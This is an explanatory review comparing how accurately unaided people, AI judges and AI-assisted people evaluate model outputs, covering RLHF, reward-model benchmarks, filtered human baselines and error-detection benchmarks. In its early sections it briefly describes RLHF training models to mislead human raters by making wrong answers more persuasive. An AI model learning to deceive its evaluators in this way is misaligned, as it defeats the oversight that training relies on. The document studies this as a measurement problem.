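# How well people, AI judges and people helped by AI critics evaluate model outputs

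## Who evaluates model outputs, and how evaluators are scored

A large language model writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Its developers need to know whether that text is good, for example whether a summary includes the main point or whether code does what the user asked for. Software can sometimes check the output against a known answer, but more often a person or an AI model has to read and judge it. Developers use these judgments to train and test models, so unreliable judges limit how reliable a model can be.

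The judge of a model's output may be a person, another model, or a person who reads a model's criticism before deciding. Judging gets harder for people as models improve. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues predicted in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) that models would soon reach a point where even seasoned experts could not reliably assess their work. Much of the research comparing the three kinds of judge tests whether help from a model can delay that point.

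### How human judgments train a model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks into four steps. First, people called annotators rank several outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. If several annotators ranked the same outputs, the developer combines their rankings, for example by majority rule. The developer then trains a reward model on the results. This is a second model that gives any output a score meant to match the annotators' judgment. Finally, the developer adjusts the original model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Some related methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train on the annotators' choices directly.

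Annotators see only a small part of what the training rewards. A reward model scores outputs in their place, and it tends to miss the mistakes they miss. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an output is correct, how people rate it, and what score it gets in training. Training raises the score, and this also raises correctness as long as the score tracks it. But people short of time overlook subtle mistakes, and they tend to approve answers that are long, assertive or flattering. If most annotators prefer a wrong answer that is well argued to a short correct one, the reward model learns to give persuasive arguments high scores whether or not the conclusion holds. Training then produces more answers of that sort, even if no developer intends it.

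Researchers usually score a reward model by the share of pairs it ranks correctly. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that this score counts all wrong rankings equally, although some do no harm to training and a few even help it. The paper also notes that the score is often a poor guide to how well a model performs after RLHF. A gain of a few points in an evaluator's accuracy may therefore matter a great deal for training or hardly at all.

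### The evaluators and their tasks

The model whose outputs are under review is the generator, and whoever or whatever reviews them is the evaluator.

An unaided human judges outputs without seeing a model's verdict or criticism, but studies differ in what other help they allow. McAleese and colleagues let their reviewers run code and consult reference manuals. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check facts and let them do research online.

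An AI judge is a model that gives the verdict itself. A reward model is similar, and is trained to score outputs as people would. AI judges are fast and cheap, but they have their own biases. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists tendencies to be swayed by the order of the answers, their length, and whether the judge wrote them. A generator trained against an AI judge can also learn to make wrong answers more convincing without making them more accurate, a problem that people's judgments cause too.

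An assisted human makes the decision with help from a model. The model may be an AI critic, which describes possible problems in an output, or it may gather evidence. Jain and colleagues distinguish this from "hybridization", where people and an AI evaluate outputs separately and a rule determines which verdict counts for each item. The rule might use the AI's verdict when its confidence is high and the people's verdict otherwise.

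These evaluators do two main tasks. In one, the evaluator looks for errors in a single answer and either judges it sound or flawed or writes down what is wrong with it. Researchers often plant errors so that they know what there is to find; errors that the generator made itself are called natural errors. In the other task, the evaluator sees a preference pair, which is two answers to the same prompt, and picks the better one. Guessing would be right on about half of the pairs, so a score of 60% is only 10 percentage points better than chance.

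### An invented example

In an invented example, 40 of 100 answers are flawed and 60 are sound. A person working alone flags 20 of the flawed answers and raises 3 false alarms, which are sound answers flagged as flawed. An AI judge flags 30 of the flawed answers and raises 15 false alarms. The same person, helped by an AI critic, flags 29 and raises 7 false alarms.

| Evaluator | Flawed answers found | False alarms | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
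|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided human | 20 of 40 | 3 | 50% | 87% | 77% |
| AI judge | 30 of 40 | 15 | 75% | 67% | 75% |
| Assisted human | 29 of 40 | 7 | 72.5% | 81% | 82% |

Recall is the share of real errors that the evaluator found. Precision is the share of reported errors that were real, which was 20 of 23 for the unaided human. Accuracy is the share of all 100 verdicts that were right, whether the evaluator passed a sound answer or caught a flawed one.

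The AI judge misses one fewer error than the assisted human but raises eight more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if one missed error does more harm than eight false alarms. That could be true for a security hole in banking software, but it is unlikely for a misplaced comma.

Precision also depends on how many of the answers are flawed. Suppose only 10 of the 100 were flawed, and each evaluator flagged flawed and sound answers at the same rates as before. The AI judge would still flag a quarter of the sound answers, giving 22 or 23 false alarms and only 7 or 8 correct flags. Its precision would drop from 67% to 25%, and the unaided human's would drop from 87% to about 53%. A test in which errors are common can therefore make an evaluator look more trustworthy than it would be in ordinary use, where errors may be rare.

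When evaluators write criticism in their own words, someone has to decide whether it identifies a real problem. McAleese and colleagues had people rate whether a critique covered the serious problems and whether it caught one particular known bug, which are both close to measuring recall. People also rated whether the critique included made-up bugs or nitpicks, meaning complaints too small to matter, and these ratings serve as a measure of precision. Recall trades off against precision because longer critiques catch more problems but also invent more.

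### Agreement and majority vote

Agreement is how often two evaluators give the same verdict, and it can be high when both are wrong. Two evaluators who passed all 100 of the invented answers would agree every time but be right on 60. Inferring accuracy from agreement takes extra assumptions, which become important when experts grade mathematical proofs. Coyne describes two common checks on annotators: comparing their verdicts with "gold" labels the developers wrote, and measuring how much annotators agree. Agreement on a factual question suggests that the annotators are converging on some real standard. But Coyne argues that there is no reason to expect much agreement about what a community finds offensive, and that disagreement there does not show that anyone judged badly.

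A majority vote takes the verdict that most of the evaluators gave. It usually beats the average individual because evaluators who are right can outvote the few who are wrong. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote of five or six raters was right 80.6% of the time. Five raters who were each right 75% of the time and made mistakes independently would reach about 90% by majority vote. The shortfall suggests that people tend to make mistakes on the same sentences, and adding more raters does little to correct these shared mistakes.

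Anyone comparing humans with an AI judge therefore has to state which human score they use. Many AI scores are themselves votes. Jain and colleagues, for example, sampled their model 50 times on each sentence and took the most common rating among the samples that passed a format check.

### Does help improve the person, and does the person improve on the AI?

Uplift is the assisted human's score minus the unaided human's. In the invented example, assistance raises recall by 22.5 points and accuracy by 5 points but lowers precision by 6 points. Complementarity is a stricter standard that requires people and AI together to outscore both the people alone and the AI alone. The invented team meets it on accuracy, scoring 82% against 77% for the unaided human and 75% for the AI judge, but fails it on recall, where the AI judge alone scores higher.

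Evidence that people do better with AI help can be mistaken for evidence that the combination beats both the person and the AI working alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that had tested people, AI systems and the two combined. It measured differences in Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation. On average, combinations beat people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect, but did worse than the better of the two partners working alone by 0.23.

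When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (effect size 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research group's experiments, which used the same set-up on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 90%. They hypothesize that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI, while people who are weak at it do not, and may follow the AI when it is wrong (over-reliance) or ignore it when it is right.

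This is discouraging for evaluation, where AI judges increasingly outscore people. The losses were also concentrated in tasks where people chose among fixed options, as evaluators do when they pick the better of two answers or call an answer flawed or sound. But the experiments are old for this field, and their design may have held people back. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answer as they went along. Results in those conditions were better by 0.34, although the range of uncertainty just reached zero. None of the papers had varied feedback within an experiment, so other features of those studies could explain the difference.

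For people and AI to do better together than either does alone, they also need to make different mistakes. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this on questions about knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception. GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, got 68.9% right, and people got 49.9% by majority vote. The people were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them would have scored only about 78%. Combining their answers according to each side's confidence scored 69.3%.

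None of these figures measures evaluator lag, which is the growth in the number of errors an evaluator misses as generators improve. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of automatic checkers, cites a study in which one checker's rate of rejecting wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the generator got stronger. A lower rate doesn't necessarily mean more missed errors, because a better generator may also make fewer errors. For example, an evaluator that goes from catching 30 of 40 errors to catching 4 of 10 misses 6 errors instead of 10, even though its recall has fallen. To measure lag, researchers have to test the same evaluators on a series of generators and count missed errors as well as measure recall.

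### What a human baseline has to state

A human baseline is the score of a particular group of people on a test. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that machine-learning researchers conventionally treat a problem as solved once the best system, working alone, beats the human baseline. They would like the field to test teams of people and AI as well. Beating the baseline proves little if the people were rushed, badly paid or new to the subject.

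*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, but most of its guidance on human baselines also applies to evaluators. Under the standard, a report should give the number of people, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them. It should also state the time limit, the tools people could use, what motivated them to try hard, and how long they spent. It should give an uncertainty range for the human score and mention any difference between the people's test and the model's, such as a shortened set of questions.

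Comparing evaluators also requires knowing how many people judged each item, since individual and majority scores can differ by several points, and where the correct labels came from. If the labelers were no more expert than the people being tested, an AI judge that notices an error the labelers missed will be marked wrong.

Wen and colleagues describe their evaluators in unusual detail. They hired 35 people through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, to judge answers to questions about long passages. All were native English speakers with experience of such reading. Each had three minutes per question and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Three to five other people, who had no time limit, supplied the correct answers. The researchers also recruited 10 students with Python experience to judge computer programs. These students had ten minutes each and could write and run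 their own tests. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), so the first group's score shows what a careful reader can check in three minutes. The same people might do much better with an hour.

Papers define "human performance" in very different ways. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025), 20 people attempted each problem, and the "human" score was the 80th percentile of their results, chosen to represent someone who was paying attention. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgment in designing experiments, uses the best human attempt at each task as its expert baseline. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions and tools as the AI. *AwarenessBench* (2026) tested 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 IT engineers,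 who could use calculators and dictionaries but not search engines or chatbots. Each choice is defensible, but the same model could beat one of these baselines and lose to another.

Evaluation reports are often incomplete. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard and found that many details were reported inconsistently and a few were missing from all three. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue that when readers would expect a human baseline, they cannot fully interpret a claim about a model's ability without one. Their own audit focused on the AI side of the comparison and found that, across thousands of papers that tested language models, the typical paper used a model well behind the best one publicly available at the time of testing. Only 18.4% of the papers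 they could examine in full stated when the testing took place.

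## Human scores on reward-model benchmarks

A reward-model benchmark is a fixed set of preference pairs, each with a label marking the better answer. The score of a reward model or AI judge is the share of labels it matches. Papers on these benchmarks often report a human percentage beside the AI scores, but it often isn't a test score, so the two can't be compared directly. The human percentage may measure how often the people who made the labels agreed with one another, or how often people agreed with labels that came from a model.

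### Multimodal RewardBench 2

In *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026), humans scored above 90% and the best AI judge tested scored 75% to 80%. The benchmark covers pictures as well as text, with 1,000 preference pairs for each of four tasks. In text-to-image generation, a model draws a picture from a description. In image editing, it changes one or more pictures as instructed. In interleaved generation, it produces text and pictures together, as in an illustrated how-to guide. In multimodal reasoning, it solves a visual problem, sometimes by sketching as it goes. The answers came from 23 models and agents (models that can call software tools).

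| | Text to image | Image editing | Interleaved | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' agreement with each other | 95.3% | 96.3% | 95.2% | – | 95.6% (three tasks) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 70.2% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | 71.3% | 75.1% | 66.6% | 70.9% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 65.0% | 61.5% | 51.9% | 59.7% |

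GPT-4o, which many older benchmarks use as their judge, does little better than guessing on the reasoning pairs. The newest judge in the table is from November 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what judges can do in late 2026.

AI judges were less accurate when comparing two outputs of the same generator. On text-to-image pairs, Gemini 3 Pro matched the label 79.7% of the time when the two images came from different models and 70.4% when they came from the same one. The lower figure is more relevant to RLHF, where a reward model ranks outputs of the single model being trained. When Hu and colleagues asked a judge nine times and took the majority verdict, accuracy rose by about one point for the GPT and Gemini models and not at all for the Qwen3-VL models, which suggests that a judge makes mostly the same mistakes each time.

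Specialised reward models did no better. ImageReward, trained on people's choices between pictures, scored 54.0% on the text-to-image pairs. Hu and colleagues offer one explanation that would be a case of evaluator lag: several of these reward models learned from the outputs of earlier generators and lose accuracy on newer, more capable ones.

### Where the human figure comes from

The 95.6% score comes from the same people who made the labels. For the three generative tasks, Hu and colleagues hired professional annotators at $85 an hour through Surge AI, a data-labelling company. Three annotators rated each pair of answers on a seven-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, without knowing which models had produced them. The annotators rated about 5,900 pairs in all.

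The researchers then removed every pair on which the ratings spanned more than four points, the average fell close to the middle of the scale, or the majority vote was a tie. About half the pairs remained, and the majority vote on each became its label. The 95.6% is the annotators' agreement on these remaining pairs, excluding ties. The annotation company had also flagged disagreements for review, and annotators changed their judgments when persuaded, which may have raised agreement further.

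The AI judges' test differed from the annotators'. Each AI judge judged every pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and both verdicts counted, so a judge that always chose the first answer would score exactly 50%. The AI judges' verdicts also played no part in setting the label, whereas an annotator's vote was one of the three that decided it. Having a vote can raise an annotator's score considerably, since if three people flipped coins, each would match the majority of the three on 75% of pairs.

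The reasoning task has no comparable human figure because annotators assessed the reasoning in one response at a time rather than choosing between two. Hu and colleagues paired the responses afterwards, using the problems' known answers and the annotators' assessments. The better response had to have the right answer and reasoning in which all three annotators found no major error. The worse response had either a wrong answer or a right answer with reasoning that all three annotators faulted. Because the assessments used for the labels had to be unanimous, an individual annotator could hardly disagree with them.

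### What filtering does to the scores

Dropping the pairs that people disagree about raises the human score even if nobody judges better. Suppose three annotators judge 1,000 pairs. In 500 of them, one answer is clearly better, and each person picks it 95% of the time. In the other 500, opinion is divided, and each person picks the more popular answer 60% of the time. If the majority vote sets the labels, a fourth person will match about 74% of the labels.

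If the researchers keep only the pairs on which all three annotators chose the same answer, about 569 pairs remain, of which 429 are clear and 140 are close. The fourth person matches about 85% of the remaining labels, and the original three match 100%. The rise from 74% to 85% comes from removing close pairs, and the further rise to 100% comes from scoring the same people whose votes decided which pairs to keep.

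Hu and colleagues used a looser rule than unanimity, so their annotators scored a little below 100%. Gemini 3 Pro's 76% should be compared with the score a fourth annotator would get on their benchmark, which is unknown but probably below 95.6%. The gap of roughly 20 points between 76% and 95.6% therefore probably overstates how far the AI judge trails an ordinary careful person.

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) measured the same effect on text. It used GPT-4 to label answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, then checked the labels against people's choices. On randomly chosen pairs, the labels matched people's choices 75.4% of the time for helpfulness and 78.0% for harmlessness. On another sample, filtered to keep only pairs that three annotators judged unanimously, the same labelling method matched people 84.7% of the time for helpfulness and 97.6% for harmlessness. The increase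 came from the different pairs rather than from any improvement in GPT-4, though filtering may not explain all of it because the two samples also contained different questions.

This kind of filtering is sensible for ranking AI judges against each other, because a pair on which people are evenly split has no right answer and only adds noise. But it is misleading for the researchers to report the agreement that their filter produced as if it were human skill.

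Multimodal RewardBench 2 also filters its pairs in a way that disadvantages the AI judges. Before any annotator saw the generative pairs, nine AI judges evaluated each pair in both orders, giving 18 verdicts. Hu and colleagues discarded any pair on which at least 90% of the verdicts (17 or 18) agreed, then scored the same nine judges on the remaining pairs. If the near-unanimous verdicts were mostly right, the filter removed the pairs these judges would have found easiest. The researchers argue, reasonably, that the high threshold and the variety of judges limit the loss to near-trivial pairs. But such pairs also come up in ordinary use, where they count towards a judge's accuracy.

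Together, the filters select for pairs on which AI judges disagree but people agree. GPT-5 was one of the nine judges and Gemini 3 Pro was not, so the filter may have raised Gemini 3 Pro's score relative to GPT-5's. That cannot explain Gemini 3 Pro's whole lead, because the lead is largest on the reasoning task, for which Hu and colleagues describe no such filter.

Pairs that AI judges find easy tend to be somewhat easier for people too. Zhou and colleagues had two models compare each of their pairs ten times and used the consistency of the verdicts to measure confidence. Human annotators agreed with one another 66% of the time where confidence was below 70%, and 79% of the time where it was above 90%. Removing the pairs that AI judges find easy should therefore lower human scores by a few points. In Multimodal RewardBench 2, the second filter, on human disagreement, raised human scores by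 more than that.

### Human figures on other benchmarks

People score much lower with less filtering or with labels from another source. For RMB, GPT-4 listed up to five features that a good response to each prompt should have, then rated each response from 1 to 5 by how many it had. Two responses formed a pair if their ratings differed, but not by too much. Three university students then compared the responses in 200 randomly chosen pairs from RMB and from RewardBench, an older and widely used benchmark. They had to pick one response from each pair.

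The annotators agreed with each other on 70% of RMB's helpfulness pairs and 86% of its harmlessness pairs. They agreed with GPT-4's labels on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. Since they agreed with each other more often than with GPT-4 on harmlessness, some of GPT-4's harmlessness labels probably go against what most people think.

Several AI judges scored higher than these human figures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched 83.8% of the helpfulness labels, and GPT-4o matched 81.4% of the harmlessness labels. These scores don't show that the models judge better than people, because the labels reflect GPT-4's judgments, and a model that judges like GPT-4 will score well whether or not people would agree.

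Before deciding, the students also saw GPT-4's list of features for each prompt and five more from Claude 3 Opus, and chose the five that seemed most important. Sharing criteria with the model that set the labels may have made their choices more like that model's. Measuring this effect would require comparing them with a second group that judged without AI help, as the experiments with AI critics did.

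On RewardBench, the same annotators matched 74.8% of the helpfulness labels and 89.1% of the harmlessness labels. Zhou and colleagues attribute the higher harmlessness figure to simpler pairs, in which one response refuses a dangerous request and the other complies. The annotators matched 72.4% of the labels in Chat Hard, the category of difficult conversations.

Small reward models come close to that last figure. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 language models, none larger than about 10 billion parameters. Those built from five instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, scored between 65.6% and 71.3% on Chat Hard. All 40 scored about 90% to 95% on RewardBench's ordinary chat category, which is too narrow a range to rank them.

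With a sample of 200 pairs, the margin of error is at least 6 points either way, so the students and the best of the five reward models may be equally good at matching the Chat Hard labels. If people really reject more than a quarter of those labels, a reward model that scored 95% on them would agree with many labels that people reject.

*LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent AI judges on law, a harder subject for annotators. It contains 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks, from reciting statutes to drafting indictments. Legal annotators wrote a rubric listing what a sound answer must contain, and software rules or a model scored the answers. An annotator then checked each pair, and the researchers kept only the pairs where the annotator agreed with the automatic result. In a further double-blind check of 5% of the pairs, annotators agreed with one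 another about 80% of the time, and with the automatic labels about as often.

Claude Opus 4.7 scored 86.9% on the full benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored 83.7%, and GPT-4o scored 74.6%. The first two scores are higher than the human figure, but that figure comes from only 5% of the benchmark, or about 67 pairs, so it could be off by some 10 points in either direction. It also measures how often two people agree, which understates how often each is right. If two people each pick the right one of two answers 89% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on only 80% of pairs. On that assumption, the annotators would be slightly more accurate than Claude Opus 4.7.

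| Benchmark | Who set the labels | Human figure | Best AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench 2, generative tasks (Hu and colleagues) | Majority of three annotators, after removing disagreements | 95.6%, agreement with each other | 74% to 76%, Gemini 3 Pro |
| RMB, helpfulness (Zhou and colleagues) | GPT-4 | 75.4%, agreement with the labels | 83.8%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| RMB, harmlessness (Zhou and colleagues) | GPT-4 | 78.0%, agreement with the labels | 81.4%, GPT-4o |
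| LegalRewardBench (Huang and colleagues) | Rules or a model, confirmed by one annotator | About 80%, agreement with each other | 86.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 |

People score much higher than AI judges on benchmarks where the pairs were selected by human agreement, and lower where a model or a set of rules proposed the labels. The benchmarks also differ in subject and date, so the table cannot isolate the effect of labelling. It also does not support a general claim that people are better or worse than AI judges at comparing answers.

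### Preference labels and correctness labels

What it means to score above or below people also depends on what the label records. A preference label records which answer people like better, so a judge can predict their preferences well or badly but cannot be more right than they are. A correctness label records which answer is right by a standard other than opinion, such as an answer key or the result of running the code. People can misjudge which answer is right, so an AI judge can be more accurate than they are.

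*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), the predecessor of Multimodal RewardBench 2, divides its general-purpose pairs into correctness pairs and preference pairs. Three annotators judged whether each answer was correct and which of the two was better. If the majority found one answer correct and the other incorrect, the pair was classed as a correctness pair. If the majority found both correct or both incorrect, it was classed as a preference pair and labelled with the answer the majority preferred. The researchers dropped a pair when the three annotators gave three different verdicts on which answer was better, or when most of them saw no difference.

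A correctness label of this sort is still a majority opinion. People are needed even when there is an answer key, because a response can reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. For exam and mathematics questions with known answers, Yasunaga and colleagues paid subject experts $250 an hour to read the reasoning behind responses that had reached the right answer. They removed 40% of the samples because the experts found flaws in that reasoning.

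#### What a score says about preferences

An AI judge can beat an individual at matching preference labels without having better judgment. Suppose that for each pair of answers, 70% of people prefer the same one. A person picked at random matches the majority 70% of the time, and a model that has learned what most people like could match it every time. The model would be useful for predicting what a large group of users will prefer, but its higher score would not show that the other 30% were mistaken.

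A low score also does not show that the AI judge is mistaken, since it may be applying different rules. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that a reward model has to capture more than quality, including when to refuse a request, and that this depends on the policies of the organisation using it. He concludes that such reward models are not really comparable with one another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first on RMB's helpfulness pairs but scored only 76.4% on harmlessness, which may reflect poor judgment or a different view from GPT-4's of when to refuse.

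#### What a score says about correctness

In 100 of the reasoning pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2, the right answer was text only and the wrong one included pictures. GPT-5 picked the right answer in 40% of its verdicts on these pairs and GPT-4.1 in 13.5%, both worse than chance. Where the right answer was the one with pictures, they picked it 88% and 81.5% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro leaned the same way but less strongly, picking the right answer 72% of the time when it was text only and 87% when it had pictures. Favouring illustrated answers might pass as taste if the labels recorded preferences, but in these pairs choosing the wrong answer is an error.

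An AI judge that scores above people on correctness labels may be the better judge, but only if the labels are reliable. If 90% of a benchmark's labels are right, a judge that never makes a mistake will score 90%, while one that has learned the labelers' habits, including their mistakes, can score 100%. Above 90%, a higher score reflects closer agreement with the labelers rather than better judgment.

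Legal questions fall between the two kinds of label. Huang and colleagues gave five AI judges the reference answer to each question and measured how their scores changed. On tasks such as predicting a sentence or the outcome of a case, all five improved, by 6 to 15 points. GPT-5.2 went from 78.9% to 93.9%. The labels for these tasks thus depend heavily on knowing a fact, and an AI judge that knew more law than the annotators could beat them. On drafting legal documents, three judges improved and two got worse. A single reference answer is much less help in deciding which of two indictments is better written.

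Some labels that appear to measure correctness actually record raters' opinions. Gehrmann asked AI judges whether the source article supported each of 7,793 summaries, a question that should have a checkable answer. The labels came from human raters, and such raters agree with one another only 73% of the time on this question. The AI judges matched the labels 70% to 74% of the time, about as often as a second rater would. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other on 89% of the summaries.

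Gehrmann takes the high agreement as a sign that the two models respond to similar features of the text. Both models could be right where the raters made mistakes, or both could be making the same mistakes, and only carefully rereading the articles could show which. An older, specialised model trained on the same kind of ratings predicted the raters' scores better than any of the AI judges, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with at most 0.50. It may be better at the task, or it may have learned quirks of the raters that are unrelated to a summary's accuracy.

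#### Testing a judge by its choices

A judge's usefulness can also be tested without a human score, by having it choose among a model's answers and checking whether its choices are better. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o produce eight answers to each question on EMMA, a test of visual reasoning, and had GPT-5 pick one. Accuracy rose from 32% to 45%, although GPT-5 matches only 70% of the labels on the reasoning pairs. Across their experiments, judges with higher benchmark scores also chose better answers, with correlations above 0.8.

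Huang and colleagues found a smaller gain in law. When Claude Opus 4.5 chose among four answers from a small model, the average score on two legal tests rose from 51.0 to 54.3, based on 50 questions from each. If people chose from the same sets of answers, they could be compared directly with AI judges on questions where neither had set the labels.

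## Expert scores on error-detection benchmarks

Error-detection benchmarks test evaluators on answers that experts have already labelled flawed or sound. People did far better than any model on ReaLMistake (April 2024), but the best models equalled or beat experts on most of the datasets in FindTheFlaws (March 2025). The two benchmarks differ in almost everything that affects a human score, so these results don't show that models overtook people within a year.

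### ReaLMistake

*Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReaLMistake, a benchmark of 900 answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. All the errors occurred naturally. To collect enough of them, the researchers designed three tasks that were difficult for models but that people could check with high-school mathematics and facts from Wikipedia. In the first, the model writes a mathematics word problem that meets a list of requirements, then solves it. In the second, it checks every part of a claim against a passage of evidence. In the third, it answers a factual question, or calls the question unanswerable if it contains a false detail or depends on events after a stated date. GPT-4 made errors in about 62% of its answers and Llama 2 70B in about 80%.

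Fourteen faculty members and graduate students spent about 90 hours labelling the answers. One person labelled each answer and another checked it. For the human score, three annotators judged 35 answers for each task and generator, 210 in all, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the labels.

The paper reports F1, which is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, so it is high only when both are high. On GPT-4's word problems, people had 100% precision and 81.8% recall, giving an F1 of 90.0. The GPT-4 judge in the table is a later version (January 2024) than the GPT-4 that wrote the answers.

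| Generator and task | People, recall | GPT-4, recall | Claude 3 Opus, recall | People, F1 | GPT-4, F1 | Claude 3 Opus, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, word problems | 81.8% | 59.5% | 35.9% | 90.0 | 70.9 | 50.1 |
| GPT-4, checking claims | 95.5% | 11.9% | 38.6% | 95.5 | 20.8 | 48.9 |
| GPT-4, answerability | 86.4% | 12.6% | 26.4% | 90.5 | 22.1 | 38.5 |
| Llama 2, word problems | 96.7% | 86.9% | 72.7% | 98.3 | 90.8 | 81.8 |
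| Llama 2, checking claims | 100% | 54.8% | 32.6% | 100 | 68.5 | 45.2 |
| Llama 2, answerability | 100% | 62.1% | 13.3% | 100 | 75.9 | 23.2 |

GPT-4 was seldom wrong when it flagged an answer, with a precision between 88% and 98%, but in two of the three tasks it missed most of the flawed answers that GPT-4 itself had written. Some weaker models had a higher F1 because they flagged almost everything. Llama 2 70B scored 69.9 on GPT-4's claim-checking answers, but only 62% of the answers it flagged were flawed, about the same share as in the whole set. Flagging every answer in that set would give an F1 of about 77, which is higher than any of the 12 models tested but well below the score for people.

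The human sample was small. Among 35 GPT-4 answers, about 22 would be flawed, so a recall of 81.8% means people missed about four. The gap between people and GPT-4 on word problems could therefore be much narrower than it looks, but on the other two tasks it is too wide to be due to chance.

The human evaluators were also better prepared. Kamoi and colleagues gave annotators nine pages of instructions and corrected their practice cases over about two weeks, while each model received a short prompt. The prompt's wording and the order of the options affected recall for many models, but barely affected the strongest ones. Written evaluation steps, repeated sampling and majority votes among models did not consistently improve results either, so poor prompting probably does not explain most of the gap.

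Both people and GPT-4 missed more errors when the generator was stronger. For every 100 claim-checking answers from each generator, the GPT-4 judge missed about 55 flawed answers by GPT-4 and 36 by Llama 2, although Llama 2 made more errors. People missed about three by GPT-4 and none by Llama 2. On word problems, people missed about 11 by GPT-4 and three by Llama 2. This pattern is consistent with evaluator lag, but two generators are too few to establish a trend, and GPT-4 may be especially likely to miss errors made by a GPT-4 model.

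### FindTheFlaws

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets of long solutions and arguments, some sound and some flawed, with expert notes on what was wrong. The paper tests five models released between October 2024 and February 2025.

Adversarial MedQA contains GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions, chosen so that GPT-4 had got 80% of them wrong. CELS contains arguments by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about law, surgery and Lojban (an invented language with a strict formal grammar). Experts labelled each sentence. In both datasets, the models made the errors themselves.

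GPT-4 planted the errors in the other three datasets. Python650 has 648 solutions to programming problems, half of them with a bug. In a separate task, evaluators assessed the dataset's arguments about whether each program works. Modified TheoremQA covers mathematics, physics and related subjects. GPQA Diamond Plus has graduate-level science questions. Experts revised most of its flawed solutions to make the errors harder to spot, much as contractors did with bugs in code for McAleese and colleagues.

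The expert baselines came from several kinds of people, except for two that did not come from people. In the table, a right verdict means correctly calling a solution, argument or sentence flawed or sound. "Errors named" is the share of flawed items for which the evaluator described the same error as the reference.

| Dataset | Source of the expert baseline | Right verdicts, expert | Right verdicts, best model | Errors named, expert | Errors named, best model |
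|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | One outside clinician per question | 57.7% | 84.2% (o3-mini) | 34.4% | 66.2% (o3-mini) |
| Python650, programs | The second of two annotators | 98.4% | 97.2% (o3-mini) | – | – |
| Python650, arguments | Usually the second annotator | 92.2% | 89.7% (o3-mini) | 59.6% | 60.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| CELS law | One outside expert | 89.5% | 89.0% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 58.7% | 81.9% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
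| CELS surgery | Majority of three clinicians, 20 arguments | 91.1% | 91.2% (o3-mini) | 84.6% | 81.9% (o3-mini) |
| CELS Lojban | One outside expert, 20 arguments | 92.3% | 83.7% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 86.7% | 71.5% (o3-mini) |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | A model | – | 75.7% (o3-mini) | 73.8% | 65.4% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Modified TheoremQA | A model | – | 87.9% (o3-mini) | 92.6% | 74.7% (o3-mini) |

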